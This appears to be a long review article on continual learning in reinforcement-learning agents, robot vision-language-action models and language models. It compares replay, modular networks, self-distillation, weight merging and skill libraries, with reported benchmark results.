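CompoNet came first or equal first in every column, but the method in the second row, saving a copy of the network after each task, is a strong baseline. Like CompoNet, it prevents forgetting and grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but it needs no new architecture. It matched CompoNet on Space Invaders. On the robot tasks, the success rates had standard deviations of almost 0.5, so the differences among the top three methods may be noise. Composing old policies clearly helped only on Freeway.

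Two further experiments tested whether CompoNet uses its old modules sensibly. In the first, one of the five earlier modules could already solve the current Space Invaders task and the other four chose actions at random. CompoNet gave most of its attention to the useful module and learned quickly. In the second, all five earlier modules were random. The agent soon relied entirely on its internal policy and learned about as well as one trained from scratch, so the useless modules did no harm, at least in this small test.

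### Modules, penalties and replay on robot tasks

*Continual World* provides a broader comparison. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as hammering a nail, closing a window and unplugging a peg, then repeats all ten. It has a million steps for each of these 20 tasks. The network has separate output units for each one and receives a task label. These are the main results from 2021, averaged over 20 runs. They aren't comparable with CompoNet's robot scores, which come from a newer version of the tasks.

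| Method | Type | Average success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 | Equal penalty on every weight | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | Penalty by importance | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | Modules | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | Replay of all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| A-GEM | Stored examples limit each update | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

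PackNet forgot nothing and had by far the highest success rate. It even beat a network trained on all the tasks at once, which reached 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for the tasks' different reward scales. It needed only 15% more training time than fine-tuning and 50% more parameters.

EWC also prevented almost all forgetting, but it made the network learn new tasks more slowly than a fresh one. PackNet avoided this slowdown and learned new tasks about as fast as an unprotected network.

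Replay did poorly on this benchmark, although it has worked well on images. The researchers suspect that the cause is the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. The other methods protected only the policy and let the critic adapt freely to the current task, but the replay methods could not separate the two. The results are therefore weak evidence against replay in general. The benchmark also did not include CLEAR, which had done well on other tasks in 2018. According to Meinert and colleagues, the same researchers found in 2022 that training a policy to imitate its old behaviour on stored data reduced forgetting and improved forward transfer.

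Even PackNet made poor use of what it had kept. The researchers calculated that an agent would get a transfer of 0.46 by fine-tuning from the most helpful single earlier task each time, more than twice PackNet's 0.19. When the ten tasks were repeated, PackNet's forward transfer fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.17. The network already contained a solution to every task, but PackNet used new weights to learn them again.

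Part of the problem was exploration. At each change of task, the agent emptied its store of recent experience and began by acting at random, even if it had seen the task before. Protecting a skill in the weights doesn't help much if the agent ignores it while gathering data. Keeping the old experience or exploring with the current policy improved transfer between identical tasks.

*Continual World* tests whether networks can reuse features and weights, but not whether an agent can combine whole skills into longer behaviour, which is the main promise of hierarchy.

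### Hierarchies that learn over many tasks

In 2017, Tessler and colleagues applied a hierarchical agent to lifelong learning in the game Minecraft. *Continual World* describes the scenarios as simple and notes that the work did not use typical continual-learning methods, so it provides little evidence about how hierarchy compares with replay or weight penalties.

Wu, Gupta and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Model Primitive Hierarchical Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether skills from one task speed up the next. Their method starts with several rough models of the world, each of which predicts the next state well in only one part of the environment. In a maze, for example, one model might be accurate only in corridors that run north. Each model has a matching skill, and a gating controller decides how much weight each skill gets:

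π(a | s) = g₁(s)π₁(a | s) + g₂(s)π₂(a | s) + …

where πₖ is skill k and gₖ(s) is its weight in state s. After each step, the method checks which model best predicted what happened and trains the controller to favour that model's skill. Suppose the controller gives two skills equal weight, and their models had assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the outcome. The controller then trains towards a weight of 0.8 for the first skill.

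For each new task, the agent keeps its skills but starts with a new controller. The skills are not frozen, and continue to learn.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged ant had to reach an 80% success rate in each of ten random mazes. The baseline was PPO, which restarted from random weights in every maze because keeping its weights made it perform worse. The hierarchical agent took nearly twice as many steps as PPO in the first maze, but only about half as many over all ten. On eight tasks in which a robot arm moved boxes, the hierarchical agent was faster from the start. Each result comes from five runs.

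Wu and colleagues also checked for forgetting. They took the skills the agent had after ten mazes, added a new controller, and retrained the agent on each of the first nine mazes. It reached the target in 0.4 to 2.6 million steps, and the researchers concluded that there was no catastrophic forgetting. But because the controller was new, the test measured how quickly the agent could relearn the mazes, not whether it remembered which skill to use where. When they instead kept the controller from one maze to the next, learning was about as fast on average but varied much more between runs.

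When the researchers supplied a perfect controller from the start, the ant did not learn any of the mazes. It practised only one skill in the first corridor, so it could not walk when it turned the corner and the controller switched to another. With a learned controller, the ant practised basic walking with several skills before they specialised.

The method also depends on a good choice of models. The researchers built most of them by adding noise to the simulator's correct answer. The agent failed on the third maze when all the models were equally good everywhere, and on the fifth when it had only two models, one for horizontal corridors and one for vertical ones. In a modified set of mazes, models learned from data worked almost as well as the handmade ones, but the researchers still decided where each model should specialise.

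### Choosing skills without task labels

*Hierarchical Orchestra of Policies* (Cannon and Şimşek, 2024) removes the need for task labels. The method, HOP, saves a copy of the agent's policy every 500,000 steps and tests it. If an episode goes well enough, HOP stores its states as "trusted" states for that copy. A saved policy becomes active whenever the current state closely resembles one of its trusted states (cosine similarity above 0.98).

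The agent then combines the active policies with the one it is learning, which has a weight of 1. If three saved policies are active, the newest has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3 and the oldest 1/4. Newer policies count for more because they have usually had more training. Each saved policy also includes the mixture that was in use when HOP saved it, which gives the system its hierarchy.

Cannon and Şimşek trained agents on one video game for three million steps, on a second game for another three million, and then on the first game again. They used three pairs of games, with four runs for each pair.

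| First and second game | Steps to regain the old score: PPO | HOP | Final score: PPO | HOP | Progressive networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, Climber | 2.68 million | 1.04 million | 12.14 | 18.15 | 15.98 |
| Ninja, StarPilot | Over 3 million | 1.70 million | 6.79 | 8.73 | 7.97 |
| Ninja, CoinRun | 1.37 million | 0.72 million | 8.33 | 8.37 | 7.83 |

HOP recovered much faster than PPO, and its final scores were at least as good as those of progressive networks, which received task labels. But HOP still had to recover, which means it had forgotten something. Progressive networks did better than HOP at the start of the return to the first game, when the label immediately selected the right column.

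HOP's rule for choosing skills is fixed, so further training can't make the agent forget it. The rule can still lead to bad choices because it compares only what the agent sees. Two tasks with the same scene but different goals would activate the same policies. Meinert and colleagues describe an alternative by Kessler and colleagues, which keeps a separate set of outputs for each task and uses rewards to find the right set. That agent has to try some wrong behaviour first, and it needs task boundaries during training.

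Storage is a larger problem for HOP than for methods that add one module per task, because HOP adds policies as time passes. It had 18 policies after nine million steps on two games, and at that rate would have 180 after 90 million steps on the same two games. Its thresholds for similarity and success also need careful tuning to suit every task the agent is likely to meet, which is difficult when future tasks are unknown.

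### When an old skill no longer fits

Skills can become outdated when a robot's joints wear, door handles change or cameras move. CompoNet can correct an old policy's output, but only by adding another module. Its frozen modules also work properly only if their inputs keep the same form. Malagón and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same available actions and similar states.

Letting skills continue to learn avoids this problem but brings back the risk of forgetting. HOP has some of this risk because training can still adjust a saved policy in the states where it is active. Malagón and colleagues also mention a modular method by Mendez and colleagues that speeds up new learning but needs replay to protect its modules. Changing one skill can also disrupt others. Bagaria and colleagues, cited by Meinert and colleagues, found that options learned separately may stop working in sequence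 once one of them changes. For example, if a robot's walking skill changes so that it stops a step further from the door, its door-opening skill may no longer be able to start.

Anand and Precup (2023) tried a compromise, which Meinert and colleagues also describe. The agent estimates future reward as the sum of two parts. One changes slowly and holds what stays true over time, while the other changes quickly and corrects for current conditions. The agent adapted when rewards reversed without warning in a world that never reset. But the experiment did not separately measure how well the agent retained earlier abilities, and the method covers only value estimates, not whole skills.

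### Ten requirements for one agent

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Meinert and colleagues argue that lifelong reinforcement learning is a problem of integration, because success on each part separately does not show that one agent can manage them all. They propose ten "desiderata", or desirable properties, for a single agent:

| Property | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
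| Task-free, non-episodic online learning | Learn throughout one life, without task labels, boundaries or resets |
| Stability and plasticity | Keep useful abilities and remain able to learn |
| Bounded adaptive capacity | Stay within stated limits on storage, model size and computation |
| Adaptive hierarchical computation | Use more levels of processing for harder problems, and revise those levels |
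| Active sensing | Choose what to observe and in how much detail |
| Memory and long-range credit | Recall old information and trace late results to their causes |
| Reward-independent learning | Learn things before a reward makes them useful |
| World modelling | Predict what its actions will do, and update those predictions |
| Outcome trade-offs | Weigh delays, competing goals and risks |
| Concurrent hierarchical planning | Build plans from reusable parts and manage several at once |

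Bounded capacity is the hardest of these for modular methods. If tasks share structure, each new one should need fewer extra resources than the last. The agent also has to decide what to compress or discard as it approaches its limits. Progressive networks and CompoNet grow with every task, and PackNet never releases frozen weights. Meinert and colleagues found no method in their review that does all of this. They add that the limits in a test must be tight enough to matter, since the problem might otherwise not appear for a long time in a very large network.

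An agent with an adaptive hierarchy should use its full computing power only when a problem needs it. It might avoid a visible obstacle with a simple response, but use higher levels to work out whether the obstacle blocks the whole route. The agent should also be able to add or change levels as it learns. CompoNet adds levels, but only when someone announces a new task. Meinert and colleagues call adaptive hierarchy a design hypothesis, because neither a network's structure nor its response time can prove that it has a useful hierarchy.

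Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in one agent. Their review is deliberately selective, and a lack of published evidence does not prove that no such agent could exist. The list is also demanding by design. They describe it as opinionated and accept that an agent could learn continually without meeting every item.

The closest hierarchical example discussed is LiSP (Lu et al., 2021), which learns skills without a task reward and plans with them using a learned model of the world. Simulated robots using it kept operating when their target speed changed, without resets or task labels. But they started with recorded experience and a known reward function, and the tests did not show whether a growing collection of skills would keep working together.

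Other evidence also suggests that success on one property does not guarantee success on another. In Forager, a simulated world that runs without resets, methods that preserved plasticity kept the network trainable but did not help it recover information missing from its current view. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent must discover, tests prediction and planning, but it divides each game into marked levels and allows resets, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could learn throughout one continuous life.

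Meinert and colleagues propose a small game to test several of the properties together, but have not yet published results for any agent. They suspect that a large language model could solve it mostly with knowledge from pretraining, so they want researchers to report each agent's size, pretraining data and compute use alongside its score.

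## Do large pretrained models still forget?

Large pretrained models still forget. Robot policies with billions of weights forget most of their earlier tasks if they train only on new ones, both in simulation and on real arms. Replay prevents most of this forgetting, and large models need fewer stored examples than small networks do. Language models also forget. Research from 2025 and early 2026 suggested that they could largely avoid it by training on their own outputs, but experiments from July and October 2026 found serious exceptions.

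### Robot policies on the LIBERO benchmark

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and returns movements. It usually learns a task by imitating recordings of a person steering the robot through it.

LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023, is the usual simulated test of whether such policies can learn one task after another. Researchers commonly use four of its task suites, each with ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task. LIBERO-Object changes the item that goes into a basket, and LIBERO-Goal changes what the robot has to do, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate. LIBERO-10 is the hardest suite because it changes the scene as well as the goal.

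*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared large and small policies on these suites. The large ones, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, have about three billion weights each. The small ones included BC-Transformer, which has about 15 million weights and in which only the text encoder was pretrained. During replay, half of each training batch came from earlier tasks.

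The study took a task's score just after training and measured forgetting as the average drop from that first score over all later tests. Backward transfer usually compares only the final score with the first. The table gives averages over the four suites, with success rates on a scale from 0 to 1. The column headings show how much of each earlier task's data the replay buffer held.

| Model | Forgetting, 20% stored | Forgetting, 2% stored | Forgetting, 0.2% stored |
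|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | −0.016 | 0.145 | 0.570 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.027 | 0.269 | 0.752 |
| BC-Transformer | 0.245 | 0.443 | 0.617 |

With 20% of the old data, the large models forgot almost nothing, and Pi0 even improved slightly on its earlier tasks. They also learned new tasks better. GR00T succeeded in 92% of attempts on newly learned tasks and Pi0 in 77%, compared with 59% for BC-Transformer.

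The paper's introduction says that replaying 2% of the data often gives zero forgetting. That is more optimistic than its tables, which show that Pi0 lost 14 percentage points on average at that level and GR00T lost 27. With 0.2%, GR00T lost more than the small network, partly because its starting scores were higher. A fall from 90% to zero counts as a larger loss than a fall from 40% to zero, although the skill is gone in both cases. When the researchers divided each loss by the starting score, every model showed nearly complete forgetting on LIBERO-10 with the smallest buffer.

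Without replay, both large models forgot heavily. On LIBERO-Object, Pi0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75. With EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, Pi0 lost 61 points and GR00T lost 77. EWC did little better on LIBERO-10.

GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen throughout, so its forgetting must have come from training the part that produces movements. Freezing a large pretrained core does not protect a robot's skills if all the tasks share one trainable part.

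### Is it the pretraining or the size?

To find out what protected the large models, the researchers trained three versions of Pi0. One had full pretraining on images, text and robot movements, another had only the image and text pretraining, and the third started from random weights. With 20% replay, none of the three forgot much on the first three suites, where their average losses were −0.03, 0.02 and −0.04.

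With that much replay, pretraining did not explain the low forgetting, but it did help the model learn. Its success rate was 0.66 when it started from random weights, 0.86 with full pretraining, and 0.90 with pretraining on images and text alone. Model size may account for some of the stability. Among versions of Pi0 without pretraining, the smallest lost 11 points and the largest gained 5. Pretraining affected forgetting more as the replay buffer shrank.

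The study also tested whether Pi0 had really lost the skills it could no longer perform. After training Pi0 on a new task, the researchers retrained it on the old one with all the original demonstrations. It regained its best score in 6% to 11% of the steps it had needed the first time. BC-Transformer needed 33% on LIBERO-Goal and between 136% and 187% on the other suites, so it usually took more steps to relearn a task than to learn it the first time.

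Pi0 had evidently kept much of what it needed, like the early networks that relearned old material quickly. Some of Pi0's relearning speed may come from similarities between the tasks, since practice at moving one bowl helps with moving another. A robot that has forgotten a task still fails at it until someone retrains it.

### Tests on real robots

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two physical robot arms. They trained all of the roughly 2.7 billion weights in π0.5, a successor to Pi0. Five tasks, such as hanging a cup on a rack or folding a towel, needed one arm. Five others, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a bag into a box, needed both. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps.

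| Training | One arm: final score | One arm: backward transfer | Two arms: final score | Two arms: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Tasks in turn, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | | 83.2 | |
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | | 88.0 | |

The buffer's total size was only 20% of one task's demonstrations, shared among all the earlier tasks, and it supplied only a fifth of the training batches. When the researchers cut the buffer to 0.2% on the one-arm tasks, leaving a single stored demonstration per earlier task, backward transfer was still only about −9, compared with −81 without replay.

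Replaying old data more often also reduced forgetting, but the robot learned new tasks less well. Backward transfer rose from −21 when 5% of batches came from the replay buffer to +8.7 when 50% did.

Replay also beat training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks when a model learns them all at once. On the one-arm tasks, however, nearly all the difference came from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33 and replay 100. On the two-arm tasks, the gap was spread more evenly. All the training runs used the same random seed, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

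Alternating between one-arm and two-arm tasks was harder. With the original replay settings, the robot got much worse at two-arm tasks while it learned one-arm tasks, apparently because the new training discouraged movement in the idle arm. The researchers raised the share of replay to 30% and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones. With these changes, backward transfer over the ten tasks was −2.7. They chose the new settings after seeing the original ones fail on this same sequence, so it is unclear whether they would work on a different one.

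Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests underestimate forgetting. Tasks in a simulator resemble one another closely, and models may have seen the benchmark during pretraining. Some studies also scale the robot's movements using data from the whole sequence, including tasks the robot has not reached yet. These are good reasons to be cautious about results showing near-zero forgetting on LIBERO. But without replay, Pi0 and GR00T also lost between 56 and 76 points on LIBERO, which makes the contrast between simulated and real robots less sharp.

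### When the scale changes under the robot

The scaling of movements can make a robot appear to forget. A policy usually outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, which software converts into physical movements. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, describe the usual conversion, which sets the ends of the scale at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data:

scaled action = 2 × (action − low) / (high − low) − 1

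Suppose a joint turns between −10 and 10 degrees in the first task, and the system scales this range to between −1 and 1. A turn of 5 degrees becomes 0.5. If the second task uses turns between −20 and 20 degrees and the system recalculates the scale, an output of 0.5 now means 10 degrees. When the system repeats the first task, the joint turns twice as far as it should, even if none of the weights have changed.

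Keeping the first task's scale avoids this, but that scale may be too narrow for later tasks. Hong and colleagues recorded eight general movements before training, chosen to cover the range the robot was likely to need, and kept the resulting scale fixed. They report that this performed best in all four of their real-robot task sequences, each of which also used replay. Someone must still anticipate roughly how the robot will move, but not which tasks it will be given.

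### Better replay, and reinforcement learning

Storing complete robot recordings takes a lot of space, because each contains many images. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) introduces LifelongVLA, which instead stores the pretrained model's internal features for a few randomly chosen moments. LifelongVLA adds two adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to a frozen model. One learns the current task quickly, while the other learns more slowly from replayed examples and the outputs of the previous version of the model. A learned gate sets how much each adapter contributes in a given situation.

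The researchers tested LifelongVLA on ten LIBERO tasks. When trained on one task at a time, the model succeeded only on the last, for an average success rate of 7.8%. Ordinary replay reached 70.2% and LifelongVLA 83.2%, compared with 89.6% for training on all the tasks together. Ordinary replay failed completely on one task while scoring at least 70% on each of the others, so an average can hide the loss of a whole skill.

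Those experiments all used imitation. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead trained vision-language-action models by reinforcement learning, with adapters and no replay. According to Zhu and colleagues, training on one task after another was enough to avoid catastrophic forgetting. They list this study among those that scaled movements using data from the whole task sequence, so the result needs to be repeated on real robots without that advantage. The result still fits a pattern that researchers had already found in language models.

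### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Reinforcement learning is therefore on-policy, meaning that the training data come from the current model.

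Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it changes the model's outputs less. Many ways of answering can solve a new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers are in the training data.

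They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × log[new(y) / old(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the old model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.3. One new model keeps only the old model's correct answers, in the same proportions. Another learns from a textbook that always gives B.

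| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Keeps its own correct answers | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 nats |
| Copies B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 nats |

Both new models are always right, but the second model's divergence is more than six times as large. The first divides each correct answer's probability by 0.7, so its divergence is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. The second raises B's probability from 0.1 to 1, so its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

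This calculation uses the reverse direction, KL(new ‖ old), which averages over the new model's answers and is the natural choice for describing which solutions reinforcement learning tends to find. *RL's Razor* predicts forgetting with the forward direction, KL(old ‖ new), which averages over the old model's answers. Here the forward divergence would be infinite for both new models, because they never give the wrong answers that the old model sometimes gave.

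If both new models still make mistakes 10% of the time, the forward divergences are finite. The forward divergence is 0.15 nats for a model that keeps the old proportions among its correct answers, and 2.57 nats for one that gives B with probability 0.89 and A with probability 0.01. The first model also has the lower reverse divergence.

The paper measures the divergence on questions from the new task, so a developer could monitor it without keeping old data. Its clearest test used a small network that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network then learned to label digits as odd or even, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the old outputs therefore seems to matter more than the training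 method.

Other researchers explain the pattern differently. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Howard Chen and colleagues attributed it to training on the model's own answers. It also cites Lai and colleagues, who pointed to the way rewards guide each update and found that an explicit penalty on divergence was not the main cause. These explanations overlap, because a model that learns from its own answers will often stay near its old behaviour.

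### A model that teaches itself

In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem receives no reward and so has nothing to learn from. Expert examples can supply the missing training signal, but ordinary supervised training on them may cause forgetting.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such examples while still training on the model's own outputs. The method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), works as follows:

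1. **Answer.** The model sees a question and writes its own answer.
2. **Show an example.** A copy of the model, called the teacher, sees the same question together with an expert's answer.
3. **Compare.** At each point in the model's own answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
4. **Update.** Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that it learns to behave as if it had seen the example.

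The teacher is the same model with extra information, so its answers should stay fairly close to the model's usual ones. It also gives guidance at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. The paper reports that a single model could learn several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method works only if the model can make good use of an example in its context.

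### The July 2026 challenge

Wang and colleagues compared a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). SDPO's teacher receives feedback or a correct solution instead of a demonstration. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights and Olmo-3 models with 7 billion.

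The models learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned quickly at first. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, while GRPO reached 44.7%. After the second stage, it also led GRPO in science, by 65.7% to 56.4%.

By the end of the sequence, SDPO's accuracy in mathematics had fallen back to 34.4%. It scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with 48.9% for the original model. Another version, whose teacher took on 5% of the student's changes after every step, fell to near-zero accuracy after the third stage and stayed there. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

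Wang and colleagues explain this with the same idea as *RL's Razor*. In the example with two correct answers, if the teacher sees a worked solution that ends in B, it will favour B even though A is also correct, and pull the model towards the 2.30-nat solution instead of the 0.36-nat one. They prove that the extra distance equals the divergence between the teacher's behaviour and the closest solution with the same success rate. They assume, based on earlier experiments, that this extra distance leads to more forgetting.

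A teacher that keeps changing can also pick up the student's bad habits and teach them back, possibly strengthening them each round. In a test on mathematics training, updating the teacher only every ten steps instead of at every step raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. SDPO's listed learning rate is ten times GRPO's, so larger steps may account for some of the extra drift. Wang and colleagues also did not test SDFT itself. Their results show that a model can still forget when it learns from its own outputs, but not that the original SDFT experiments were wrong.

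### Grafting an update from an earlier model

In October 2026, Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, questioned whether a model needs to train on its own outputs at all. They began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then moved the weights part of the way back:

merged weights = old weights + λ × (fine-tuned weights − old weights)

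With λ at 0.5, for example, the model keeps half of each change. This step improved performance on both new and old tasks, and removed self-distillation's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had found something similar in July. After SDPO training in mathematics, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7%. Moving the weights halfway back raised it to 62.3%.

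Wu and colleagues then extended this approach with a method they call grafting. They fine-tune an earlier version of the model, the donor, and add the resulting changes to the current model, again scaled by λ. They use an earlier version because the later stages of training make a model more likely to treat new material as another case of what it already does.

They illustrate this with a model that has two sets of weights, one for an old task and one for a new task, and a gate that divides each input between them. If the gate sends a share ε of the new task's input to the old task's weights, the ratio of the gradient on the old weights to the gradient on the new weights is ε / (1 − ε). When ε is 0.1, the ratio is 1 to 9. If later training raises ε to 0.4, the ratio becomes 2 to 3, and learning the new task disturbs the old weights much more.

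The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers chose 1,533 mathematics problems that the smaller model had failed in all 16 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions. Grafting did better than supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation on both new and old problems. On the larger model, grafting and merged supervised fine-tuning both beat self-distillation. Grafting was also about ten times faster to train, because the model did not have to write its own answers during training.

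In another experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,125 facts about an invented world, then answered questions that worded them differently. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the facts but made it worse at mathematics, while self-distillation preserved its mathematics but taught it fewer facts. Grafting did well on both with the help of a mask, which uses Fisher information, as EWC does, to find the most sensitive weights and cancel changes to them. The most selective version of the mask removed 0.1% of the directions in which the weights had changed, and the model still answered 99.5% of the questions about the new facts.

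Grafting is not yet a complete method for lifelong learning. Each experiment added one new body of data, so the results do not show what happens after dozens of grafts. The mask needs some inputs from old tasks, and the researchers chose the size of the update by trying many values. Qwen3's developer has published only the final pretrained model, so the main experiments used that as the donor. In tests on OLMo-3, whose intermediate versions are public, versions from before the end of pretraining worked better as donors.

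The July and October papers both conclude that self-distillation is not safe to use by default, but they suggest different alternatives, and neither compares grafting with GRPO. Reinforcement learning would have had little to learn from on problems the model always failed, which is where supervised examples are most useful.

### Models that write their own updates

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), has the model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as facts that follow from the text. A copy of the model trains on the notes and answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers.

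In a test with a 7-billion-weight model, training on the passage alone gave 33.5% accuracy. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7%, and using SEAL's reinforcement learning to improve the notes raised it to 47.0%. But the reinforcement learning rewarded notes only for helping with the current passage, and accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell over many successive updates. SEAL helps a model decide what to learn, but the model would still need something like replay or merging to retain it.

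Nested Learning (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) changes the design of the model instead. In a standard language model, the working record of the current text changes with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Nested Learning proposes a range of speeds between these two, with some parts of the network updating more often than others. The fast parts can adapt to recent material while the slow ones hold lasting knowledge, much as LifelongVLA's two adapters do.

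The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle and reported good results in language modelling and finding information in long texts. The models they tested had around a billion weights or fewer. The results are evidence that the design can work at a small scale, but not that a deployed assistant could learn for months without losing older abilities.

### What developers ship, and how close a solution is

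As of late 2026, widely used language models still do not update their weights after each conversation. Developers keep training them, but in stages, and then release a new version. Robot policies mostly follow the same pattern. Developers train most vision-language-action models once, on a fixed set of skills, and deploy them without further updates, as He and colleagues note.

Wu and colleagues cite the company Trajectory Labs as an example of self-distillation moving into practical use at larger scale. Adoption doesn't show whether the method preserves old skills, since a company may care mainly about performance on its customers' current tasks.

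People in the field disagree about how much this matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to AI replacing human workers. Employees become useful over months as they learn from mistakes and find out how the organisation works, and he doubts written instructions can substitute for this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise much worse than people. He described the goal as a system that learns quickly on the job, rather than one that already knows every job.

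Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He suggested that broad training and very long contexts might make most on-the-job learning unnecessary, and that researchers had a good chance of solving the rest within a year or two. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, had predicted that a satisfactory solution would come during 2026.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a model needs to change its weights at all to be a useful worker. Amodei could be right that long contexts are useful even if models continue to forget during training. For training alone, Douglas's forecast looks optimistic, because the published experiments cover a handful of tasks or a single new body of data rather than months of varied work. As of October 2026, researchers still disagreed about which training method best preserves what a model already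 knows.

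## Can an agent learn through stored skills instead of new weights?

A language-model agent can learn without changing its weights by saving what worked and reading it later. Voyager did this in the game Minecraft in 2023, and coding agents now also use files of stored instructions. On one benchmark from 2026, files written by people raised agents' average success rate from 34% to 51%, but files that agents wrote before solving a task lowered it. New entries need not overwrite old ones, so storage avoids one cause of forgetting. The agent can still overlook the right entry or follow one that is out of date.

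### How a skill library grows

The model in such an agent is frozen. The software around it, called the harness, runs its commands, manages its files and controls what text it receives. Suppose the agent has to download a monthly report from an accounting website. A typical cycle has six steps:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the harness records its actions and their results.
2. A test, a person or another model checks whether the attempt succeeded.
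3. The model writes down the useful part as a program, a set of instructions or a warning.
4. The system indexes the entry by a short description. It often converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. When a related task arrives, the system retrieves the closest entries and adds them to the model's context.
6. If an entry fails, the agent revises it, merges it with another or deletes it.

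Checking a skill before it enters the library matters because a mistake in it can spoil every later task that uses it. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers on changing skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026, and found repeated evidence that it is important both to control what enters the library and to repair it afterwards. Researchers use "skill" loosely, and Li counts six meanings, including trained adapters, which change the model.

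### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, an agent that sets its own tasks in Minecraft to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposes each task from a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures. In a desert, it might suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

GPT-4 then writes a program to do the task. The next prompt includes any error messages and feedback from the game, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent tries something else.

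Voyager stores successful programs in the library. For each new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match its plan and situation, and GPT-4 can use them as parts of a longer program. The skills form a hierarchy in which higher-level programs call simpler ones.

The table shows how many rounds of prompting Voyager needed with and without the library, averaged over successful runs. Each test had three runs. For the last four tasks, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory and put it in a new world, but let it keep the library.

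| Task | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond tool | No successes | 102 (one run) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 36 (two runs) | 19 |
| New world: golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| New world: lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| New world: compass | 26 | 18 |

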